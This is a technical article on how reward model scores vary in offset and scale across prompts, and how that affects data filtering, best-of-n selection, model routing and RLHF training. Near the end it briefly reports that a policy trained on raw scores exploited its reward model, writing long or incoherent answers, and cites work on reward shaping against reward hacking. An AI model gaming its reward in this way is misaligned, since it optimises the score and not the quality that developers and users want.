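Adding a constant to all four scores for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same number, so the ECE on RewardBench 2 does not change. Ranking accuracy, the share of prompts on which the preferred response gets the highest score, does not change either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls ranking accuracy the main measure for evaluating reward models in RLHF, and attributes its popularity to the fact that it requires only preference labels, not the true reward. Adding 100 to the scores for every second prompt would not change a model's place on a leaderboard based on ranking accuracy.

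Even a statistic that pools responses to different prompts can fail to show whether scores are comparable across prompts. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on 32 responses to each prompt, marked as correct or incorrect. One of their measures was the area under the ROC curve, which Peng and colleagues used to test comparability. But Frick and colleagues first rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removed differences in offset and scale between prompts before the responses were pooled. That suits their purpose of predicting how well a reward model would serve in policy training, but the result doesn't show whether one cutoff on the raw scores would work for every prompt.

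### Selecting responses from many prompts

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) test how well scores select responses across prompts, a decision that per-prompt offsets affect. They pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of those responses. They report accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test set is the validation split of HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, and a different annotator could rate each response. Keeping 30% of the 1,512 responses leaves 454. A random selection of that size has an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated responses gives 3.73, so the average for a reward model's selection should fall between the two.

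They also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. A share of 0 means knowing the prompt gives no information about the score, and a share of 1 means all responses to a prompt score the same. On HelpSteer2, the later data set that Wang and colleagues used, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings of the same responses, it was −0.01, which is zero within sampling error. On the original HelpSteer, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 models and LLM judges, and 0.26 for the human ratings.

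HelpSteer2's ratings may hide real differences between prompts, so the figures don't prove that the models' prompt levels are arbitrary. Its annotators rated the responses to a prompt in sequence, and the ratings of the two responses have a slight negative correlation (−0.08), as we would expect if annotators partly graded each response by contrast with the other. HelpSteer's ratings were independent, and they do differ between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the two data sets also differ in their annotators and in where the responses came from, so they cannot isolate the cause. Another weakness of the share as a test is that applying the same increasing function to all scores can change it without changing which responses a developer keeps.

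Prompt length gives a more direct sign of a real offset. On HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, every released model tested scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The annotators' average ratings hardly differed between the two halves. For 10 of the 17 models, the difference was larger than the annotators' difference by more than chance would explain. Applying the same score cutoff to every prompt with those models would discard too many answers to long prompts.

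### Training on the right prompt means

To find out whether labels can improve the levels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into two parts. Let h be the rating of a response, r its score and e = r − h the error. For the responses to one prompt,

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ( r̄ − h̄ )²

where a bar marks the average over those responses. The first part depends only on the gaps between responses, and the second only on the prompt's level. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 1 and 0, the errors are −3 and −2 and the average squared error is 6.5. Of that, 0.25 comes from the gap and 6.25 from the level.

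They trained one set of models on both parts. A second set also had both, but with the mean ratings shuffled, so that each prompt got the mean of some other prompt. A third set had no second part at all, which left the level free, as in Bradley-Terry training. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and each set included five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average rating of the responses kept, with accuracy on pairs within a prompt in brackets:

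| Training data and model size | Correct means | Shuffled means | No means | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, 1.7B | 3.345 (75.3%) | 3.234 (74.7%) | 3.226 (76.1%) | not tested |
| HelpSteer, 0.6B | 3.297 (73.4%) | 3.175 (73.7%) | 3.202 (74.2%) | not tested |
| HelpSteer2 pairs, 1.7B | 3.222 (68.1%) | 3.144 (66.4%) | 3.162 (65.0%) | 3.042 (66.8%) |
| HelpSteer2 pairs, 0.6B | 3.195 (69.1%) | 3.010 (67.8%) | 3.107 (64.3%) | 2.989 (63.2%) |

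The models trained on HelpSteer were tested on 1,123 held-out prompts from the same data set, and those trained on HelpSteer2 were tested on the 378 validation prompts. In every row, the models with correct means selected better responses than the others did. In the HelpSteer rows, the models without means were nevertheless the most accurate within prompts. A developer who chose between the two using a benchmark like RewardBench, which measures accuracy within prompts, would therefore choose the worse one for filtering.

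With 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct means beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.180 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.124 to 0.244). This nearly doubled the improvement over random selection, from 0.22 points to 0.40. The two models were about equally good at picking the best of four responses to one prompt, so nearly all of the advantage comes from comparisons across prompts.

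The correct means do not explain all of the advantage over Bradley-Terry, because the model trained without means also beat it, by 0.12 points, although neither had any information about levels. Scale may account for some of this. Regression fits gaps of the size that annotators' ratings imply, while Bradley-Terry training can keep widening the gap for a pair with one label, and a response with an exaggerated lead over the other response in its pair is more likely to reach the top 30%. The regression models also learned from ratings and the Bradley-Terry models from choices, with separately tuned settings. The fairest estimate of what the means add therefore comes from comparing models trained with and without them, which gives 0.06 points on the HelpSteer2 pairs and 0.12 on HelpSteer.

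Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 pairs with shuffled means or no means, so they trained replacements. The ranking did not change. Models trained with correct means were ahead of those with shuffled means by 0.10 points and those with no means by 0.04 points.

### Subtracting the prompt means makes selection worse

If the levels of ordinary reward models were arbitrary, removing them would improve selection or at least do no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on the six larger reward models. Two small language models wrote 12 reference responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of every candidate response. This changes no order within a prompt. All six models then selected worse responses:

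| Reward model | Trained on | Rating of kept responses, raw scores | After subtracting prompt means | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 | Choices | 3.274 | 2.941 | −0.333 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 | Choices | 3.240 | 2.976 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Choices | 3.203 | 3.055 | −0.148 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.280 | 3.130 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.331 | 3.203 | −0.128 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.313 | 3.247 | −0.066 |

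Skywork-V2 lost three-quarters of its advantage over random selection. The three models trained on choices lost more on average than the three trained on ratings, although the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require their score levels to be meaningful. Six models with different training data are too few to establish a general difference between the two groups, but the basic result is firm because the drop was statistically clear for every model and appeared whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the responses.

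Other tests gave mostly similar results. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the share of kept responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, measured by how many of the key facts they included, four of the six models got clearly worse, one got slightly worse and ArmoRM was unchanged. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer. WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on user reactions to make its scores comparable, lost 0.17.

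As with the centring penalty, the harm comes from prompts on which all the responses are good or all are bad. After centring, a mediocre answer that beats poor reference responses ranks above a good answer that only equals good ones. With Skywork-V2, centring replaced half of the 454 responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31, while those it added averaged 2.65. With every model, centring also selected fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best answers and more from the third with the worst.

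Raw scores are still far from ideal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that a developer could gain 0.36 to 0.48 points by keeping each model's order within prompts but choosing perfectly how many responses to take from each prompt. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Part of that gain is out of reach because one annotator's rating of each response is noisy. For this task, though, the comparison between prompts clearly matters more than the comparison within them.

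The two experiments are consistent. Ordinary training leaves useful but imperfect information in the levels, and removing the levels discards that information. Training with labels that constrain the levels adds more information to them.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest two reasons why a model might learn score levels that don't affect its loss, though they describe both as speculation. Training data typically has many prompts and few responses to each, so a network may generalise best by using one scale for all prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose on nearly every prompt, so the network can score them the same way everywhere. The toy reward model does this with factual errors, which have a weight of −2 on every prompt.

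One Poolwise experiment fits these explanations. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, a large share of the variation in scores was still between the original prompts, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the average score therefore seems to come from judging whether the response does what the prompt asks, a test that applies to every prompt.

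Centring may still be right for some purposes. HelpSteer's ratings contain real differences between prompts, and a model scores better on the test if it detects them. A developer who wants training data spread evenly over topics, or who knows that a model scores long prompts too low, has a reason to remove some of the difference in score level between prompts. The result also depends on which model writes the reference responses. With six responses from Phi-3.5-mini, a third small model, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, smaller than with either of the original two.

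### Thresholds and calibration layers

A fixed cutoff is a stricter test of the scores than keeping the top 30%, because it has to work on data the developer has not yet seen. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer's validation prompts in half and set each model's cutoff so that 30% of the responses in one half passed. In the other half, 26% to 35% passed, depending on the model. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoffs passed 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models and about 32% for the sixth, the older Skywork model.

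This instability matters most to someone who must plan for a set amount of data or human review. The quality of the responses that passed was steadier than their number. Their average ratings were between 3.19 and 3.39 on HelpSteer2, and between 3.17 and 3.38 on the halves of HelpSteer where the cutoffs had been set. If HelpSteer2's responses are better, a good cutoff should pass more of them. For a safety filter, the bad responses that pass matter more. The share of passing responses rated below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four models, but it rose by up to 6 points for Tulu 3 and up to 7.5 for DPA, which had started below 2% in both of its tests.

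*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends a calibration layer, which can make a cutoff easier to interpret by converting a score into, for example, the probability that annotators would rate the response 2 or higher. But if the layer applies the same increasing function to every score, it keeps their order, so the top 30% of responses stay the same.

A layer that also uses the prompt could do better, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several. One predicts the rating as

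a + b₁ (r − m) + b₂ m

where m is the average score of the reference responses, so that the level and the deviation from it can have different weights. They fitted it on half the prompts and applied it to the rest. The rating of the kept responses changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 points compared with raw scores, too little to distinguish from chance. A version that used only the level, and so ignored the individual response, did 0.09 to 0.32 points worse than raw scores. With fewer than 200 prompts to fit on, these results do not rule out a layer trained on much more data.

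It is also unclear how much a model gains from training on better-filtered data. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of preference data by raw scores and by centred scores, then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The two selections shared fewer than half their items. Yet both fine-tuned models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, and neither of two LLM judges preferred one fine-tuned model to the other.

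Neither selection produced a measurable improvement over no training, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a difference between them and does not show that the choice of filter is unimportant. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one judge picked the same answer again on at most 27% of prompts and the other on at most 12%.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

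The opposite mistake is to test scores across prompts and then use them to compare responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which is high enough that many developers would accept a judge.

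For best-of-n, Landesberg measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. The judge recovered 21%, and it picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, when guessing would manage about 25%. Prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The judge and the reference largely agreed about which prompts had good answers, which does not help to choose among the answers to one prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was only 0.27.

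The judge also used only about 20 different grades, so two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were ties. Recalibrating the grades by fitting a rising curve to reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a rising curve cannot reverse the order of two responses.

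Landesberg compared five judges on 500 of the prompts, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.23 and recovered 19%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where it recovers about half of the possible improvement. This is a rough guide for this data set. The same calculation gives 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the GPT-5 judge recovered less than that with a correlation of 0.27.

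Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at the hard choices. A developer who will sample all n responses from one language model should test the judge on responses from that model. In a pilot with 24 prompts where all the responses came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2%.

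Whether agreement about prompts counts as signal depends on how the scores are used. Landesberg treats it as inflating the correlation, which is correct for best-of-n. In the Poolwise experiments, however, the same agreement makes raw scores useful for filtering a data set.

### Routing prompts to different language models

Hasanaliyev and colleagues choose a language model for each prompt by predicting each model's average reward before any of them responds. They collected 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores that a reward model gave the responses. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the prompt's text.

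These averages were predictable, although the Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to expect that, since a prompt offset would directly change them. With one reward model, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. With the other two, it explained 29% to 45% and 22% to 44%. Predictions within a single category were usually weaker, and in a few cases worse than guessing the average.

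The levels are therefore systematic, but they may still be wrong. If a reward model added 5 to every cooking answer and subtracted 3 from every other answer, its levels would be easy to predict from the prompt but meaningless. Predictability only rules out offsets that vary randomly between prompts. The Poolwise comparison with human ratings tests whether the levels track quality.

The router sends each prompt to the model with the highest value of

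predicted reward − λ × cost

where λ sets how much reward the developer will give up to save money. The router compares models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels, even though a separate formula predicts each model's reward. In this kind of regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training rewards, and the weights depend only on the prompts. If all five formulas use the same training prompts and penalty, an offset shifts all five predictions equally.

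The prompt scale does not cancel, so it can change which model the router picks. If the large model's predicted reward is 0.5 higher than the small one's and its extra cost, multiplied by λ, is 0.8, the router picks the small model. If raters agreed more often on that kind of prompt, the same difference in quality might produce a reward gap of 1.0, and the router would pick the large model.

With all three reward models, the router had a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model or choosing at random. With two of them, it also beat a method that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. The router was trained and evaluated with the same reward model, so these results do not show that people would prefer the answers. A second experiment avoided that problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, and there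 the router nearly matched the method that was given the categories.

### A test procedure

1. List the decisions that will depend on the scores. If they all compare responses to the same prompt, steps 4 to 6 are unnecessary.
2. If the predicted probabilities matter, collect human choices on at least several hundred held-out pairs for each kind of prompt. Compute the ECE and the Brier score for each kind separately. Then simulate choices from the model's own predictions to see how large an ECE chance alone would produce.
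3. For best-of-n, sample responses from the language model that will be used, have people rate them, and measure recovery. Leave out deliberately bad responses.
4. For filtering, have people rate responses one at a time without seeing the alternatives, and give the responses to each prompt to different raters. In the Poolwise tests, 378 prompts with four responses each were enough to measure a change in the selection to within about 0.1 points. Compare the top 30% by raw score with a random 30%, and with the top 30% after subtracting prompt means. Subtract the means in practice only if that improves the selection.
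5. Check the test itself by adding a large random constant to each prompt's scores. The results of steps 2 and 3 should not change at all, and the selection in step 4 should get worse.
6. For a fixed cutoff, set it on one source of data and apply it to another. Record how many responses pass and how many of those are bad, and repeat the check whenever the prompts or the language model change.

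## Using the score in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a policy controls its responses but not the prompts it receives, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Such an offset can still make training noisier. Changing the scale of a prompt's rewards does change the best policy, and many training methods do this, sometimes unintentionally.

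### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Both sums run over all possible responses y, and π₀ is the starting policy. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets do not generally add up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide each of them by Z to get a probability distribution:

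π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting policy reweighted in favour of high-scoring responses.

Adding an offset C(x) to every score for a prompt turns exp(r/β) into exp(r/β) × exp(C/β). The extra factor is the same for every response, so it also multiplies the normalizer Z and cancels, leaving the optimal policy π* unchanged. In practice, one network handles all prompts and may not be able to match π* on each one. Even then, offsets don't change which policy scores best, because they shift the objective by the average of C(x) for every policy.

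Scale does not cancel. The formula for π* gives

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

Multiplying a prompt's reward gaps by a factor *a* has the same effect as dividing β by *a* for that prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses that the starting policy chooses equally often. If β is 0.2 and the reward gaps are 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy writes the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 98% on the second, even if the gaps differ only because of rater noise.

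When prompts share a network, a prompt whose reward is scaled by a also gets a times as much weight in the overall objective, because a·r − β·KL equals a·(r − (β/a)·KL). A larger a therefore makes training favour that prompt when improving its responses makes responses to other prompts worse.

### How offsets disturb training

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the direction of improvement from samples. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each sampled response contributes

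r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

In a policy-gradient update, each response contributes its reward multiplied by ∇ log π, the change in the network's weights that makes the response more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, ∇ log π is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. An offset added to every reward for a prompt therefore has no effect on the average update, but it can add a lot of noise in a small sample.

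Suppose a policy gives two answers to a recipe request, each half the time, and the reward model scores them 5.2 and 4.8. A single weight, the log odds of the better answer, controls the choice. Sampling the better answer gives an update of 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6, and sampling the other gives −0.5 × 4.8 = −2.4. The average update is 0.1, which favors the better answer, but the standard deviation is 2.5, so it would take 625 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.1. If the developer first subtracts the average reward of 5.0, the rewards become 0.2 and −0.2, and either sample gives an update of 0.1.

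The amount subtracted is the baseline, and the remainder is the advantage. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function or critic, which learns to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that this makes PPO sensitive to offsets. In the simplest case, a response is a single token and the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), where V is the value function. If two reward models differ only by C(x) and PPO starts with the same V for both, the advantages in the two runs differ by C(x), so PPO makes different updates from the same batch of responses.

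Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs, does not have this problem. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the choices, without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues prove that DPO's updates are the same under equivalent rewards.

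They prove the same for their own algorithm, P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one's reward as the other's baseline. Before P3O limits the size of its steps, as PPO also does, the update from a pair is

½ (r₁ − r₂) ∇ log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) )

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarising Reddit posts and on answering questions. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and DPO's answers to P3O's in 45.4%. On summaries, DPO's KL divergence from the starting model was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. However, P3O also differs from PPO in having no value function and in updating whole responses instead of single tokens, so its advantage over PPO may not come from ignoring offsets.

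The theorem about PPO also depends on the two runs starting with the same value function, V. During training, V learns each prompt's average reward, including its offset. Some developers start V as a copy of the reward model, so it includes the reward model's offsets from the beginning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach.

In practice, V may not be accurate enough to remove the offset. If average scores range from −5 to 5 across prompts, an error of 5% of that range is 0.5, which is more than the gap between the two recipe answers. Averaging the scores of several responses to the same prompt gives a baseline that removes the offset exactly.

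### Group means and standard deviations

Suppose the batch also contains a debugging request with two answers that score −4.6 and −5.4. The table shows the advantages under three baselines, where a group is the set of responses to one prompt:

| Response | Score | Minus batch mean | Minus group mean | Minus group mean, divided by group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, better | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
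| Recipe, worse | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Debugging, better | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Debugging, worse | −5.4 | −5.4 | −0.4 | −1 |

The batch mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The update reinforces both recipe answers and discourages both debugging answers, including the better one. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation of 5.0 would shrink the gaps to 0.08 and 0.16. Almost all of that standard deviation comes from the difference between the prompts, so the offsets would also affect the scale.

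Subtracting group means removes the offset and keeps the score gaps within each group. It also discards any real difference in quality between the recipe answers and the debugging answers. That difference is useful in data selection, which is why centring made selection worse in the Poolwise experiments. It is not useful for training a policy, because the policy cannot choose to answer a recipe request instead of a debugging one.

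A variant subtracts the mean score of the other responses in the group from each response's score. With G responses, this multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), giving ±0.4 and ±0.8 here. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used this kind of baseline with groups of four.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no value function. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes both the offset and the scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* standardises its fitted scores in a similar way.

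This rescaling changes the best policy as well as the noise, because GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, after rescaling the rewards. Dividing the recipe group's rewards by their standard deviation of 0.2 makes them five times larger, as if β were five times smaller. For the debugging group, the factor is only 2.5. These factors also change during training, because the standard deviation depends on the policy's current responses.

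*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. If 8 of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If only one attempt is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the division multiplies them by about four. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also does not divide each response's loss by its length, a step that penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

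Whether to divide a learned reward model's scores by their spread within a group depends on why the scores are close together. If raters find that kind of response hard to judge, real differences in quality produce small gaps, and dividing makes up for this. If the responses are about equally good, dividing turns the reward model's errors into full-sized advantages. A developer can't tell which case applies from the choices used to train the reward model, but could have people rate responses from a sample of low-spread groups and stop dividing if they also see little difference.

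### Low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the responses a policy is likely to write have similar rewards, however accurately the reward model ranks them. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise true quality more slowly than a less accurate one whose rewards for those responses vary more. The paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this.

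The reason is easiest to see for a policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response to one prompt. The slope of the average reward with respect to a response's logit is

π(y) ( r(y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The squares of these slopes add up to at most the variance of the reward, so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation. If every likely response has almost the same score, the policy barely moves. An offset changes nothing here, because it also shifts r̄, but the scale matters.

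Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also weaken the KL penalty, and many optimisers largely cancel such a uniform factor when they set their step size. It therefore makes sense to put two reward models' scores on the same overall scale before comparing them. The remaining difference is the share of variation that lies within prompts. The policy cannot learn from variation between prompts, which was large in the Poolwise tests.

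The variance of the scores also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model may work well with one starting policy and badly with another, because the two produce different responses. Developers cannot see this difference on a leaderboard that tests reward models on fixed responses. Before training, they can sample a few responses per prompt from the starting policy and compute the variance of the scores for each prompt.

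### Subtracting a reference score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) remove the offset in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before PPO begins, they sample up to five responses to each training prompt from the starting model and score them. During PPO, they subtract the mean of those scores from every reward for that prompt. Any offset is in both the reward and the mean, so it cancels. The sampled responses stay the same throughout training, so chance variation in their scores only adds a smaller fixed offset.

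They compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama models with models trained by ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged the responses, and three human annotators decided the cases where GPT-4 was undecided. On 100 prompts testing harmlessness, the new method won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%, a margin of 17.7 points with a sampling error of about 7. The paper gives the helpfulness margin as 23.0 points in one table and 18.5 in another. With one reference response instead of five, the helpfulness margin was only 2.9 points, though the harmlessness margin was still 15.7.

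The method also changed the scale of the reward. Shen and colleagues dropped a step that divided rewards by their running standard deviation, and multiplied the centred rewards by

λ = running mean of raw rewards / running mean of centred rewards

The offset matters again here because it changes λ. If raw rewards average 5 and centred rewards average 0.5, λ is 10. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves the centred rewards unchanged but doubles λ to 20. The gains may therefore come partly from a different balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

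*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested centring on its own by subtracting a reference score from each reward and training with PPO. The results matched those with raw rewards, as the derivation of π* predicts if the value function is already accurate enough to keep noise low.

The offset can also come from the reward model itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train it to predict its own average score for each prompt. An extra output reads the prompt alone and gives an estimate C, and the Bradley-Terry loss gains a small multiple of

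( r(chosen) − C )² + ( r(rejected) − C )²

They subtract C from the rewards during PPO.

Their reason is that levels which do no harm in reward model training can cause errors in policy training. Suppose both responses are technical articles whenever a training prompt asks for one, and both are advertisements whenever it asks for an advertisement. A bonus for the technical format then cancels from every comparison, like the weight on cooking in the toy reward model. But during policy training, the policy may answer a request for an advertisement with a technical article, and the bonus then favours the wrong response. In one of their examples, a standard reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15), although the prompt asked for an advertising phrase.

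Subtracting C cannot fix this, because C depends only on the prompt, so it never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. The retrained reward model did put the advertisement first, but the change must have come from the extra loss term. That term fits C, but it also shrinks the gap, as the ridge penalty does. With the weight of 0.05 that Wang, Shi and colleagues used, the loss for an isolated pair with one label is lowest at a gap of about 2.1, however clearly the responses differ.

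The results of this correction were mixed:

| Test | Standard | With the learned offset |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary chat pairs | 89.7% | 74.0% |
| Reward model, reasoning pairs | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| Policy, MMLU (knowledge questions) | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Policy, DROP (reading comprehension) | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| Policy, MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 |

Combining the method with a correction for response length produced the larger gains. It raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67, compared with 3.12 for an existing length correction alone.

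### Limiting the reward for high scores

Raw Bradley-Terry scores continue to reward improvements that people would hardly notice. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by about 2.3, so with β = 1 the best policy raises the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of ten.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the score with

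u = log σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want the policy to write the responses that the starting model would write if it produced only good ones. By Bayes' rule, such a policy is proportional to π₀ multiplied by the probability of being good. The formula for π* gives exactly this policy, with β = 1, if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. Other values of β make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker. In the example, the factor of ten falls to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

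Fu and colleagues use the probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference responses from the starting model. Both methods pass the score through a curve, so an offset no longer cancels unless the developer subtracts a reference score first. The table shows what happens to the gaps on the recipe and debugging requests, with the mean of each prompt's two scores, m, as the reference:

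| Reward used for training | Gap on recipe request | Gap on debugging request |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| log σ(r) | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| log σ(r − m) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| σ(r) | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| σ(r − m) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without centring, the policy learns almost nothing about recipes under the log-sigmoid, because their high offset puts both recipe scores on the flat part of the curve. Under the plain sigmoid, it learns almost nothing about either prompt. Centring removes the offset but not the prompt scale, so the debugging gap stays at about twice the recipe gap with either function.

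Experiments support this. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that log σ(r) without a reference gave worse results than raw rewards, while the full method, which includes a reference, gave better ones. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was a canned refusal. The full method won more comparisons than raw rewards at every KL distance from the starting model, so its advantage didn't come simply from keeping the policy closer to that model. It also made the policy less likely to write answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the reward model favoured.

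The log-sigmoid also gives a sensible way to combine reward models. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the response that does well on both criteria ranks higher.

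Fu and colleagues report much larger differences for the sigmoid. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the prompts and compared its answers with the starting model's, correcting for length:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all prompts | 67.0% |
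| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% |

With raw scores, the policy learned to exploit the reward model, and its answers became long or incoherent. Removing the prompt offsets cannot be the main reason the sigmoid helped, since rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1 did nearly as well without removing them. Both the sigmoid and the rescaling keep rewards small. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so it makes the KL penalty, whose coefficient was only 0.005, at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw rewards improved the win rate. A comparison at equal KL distance, like that of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, would show how much the sigmoid's shape adds.

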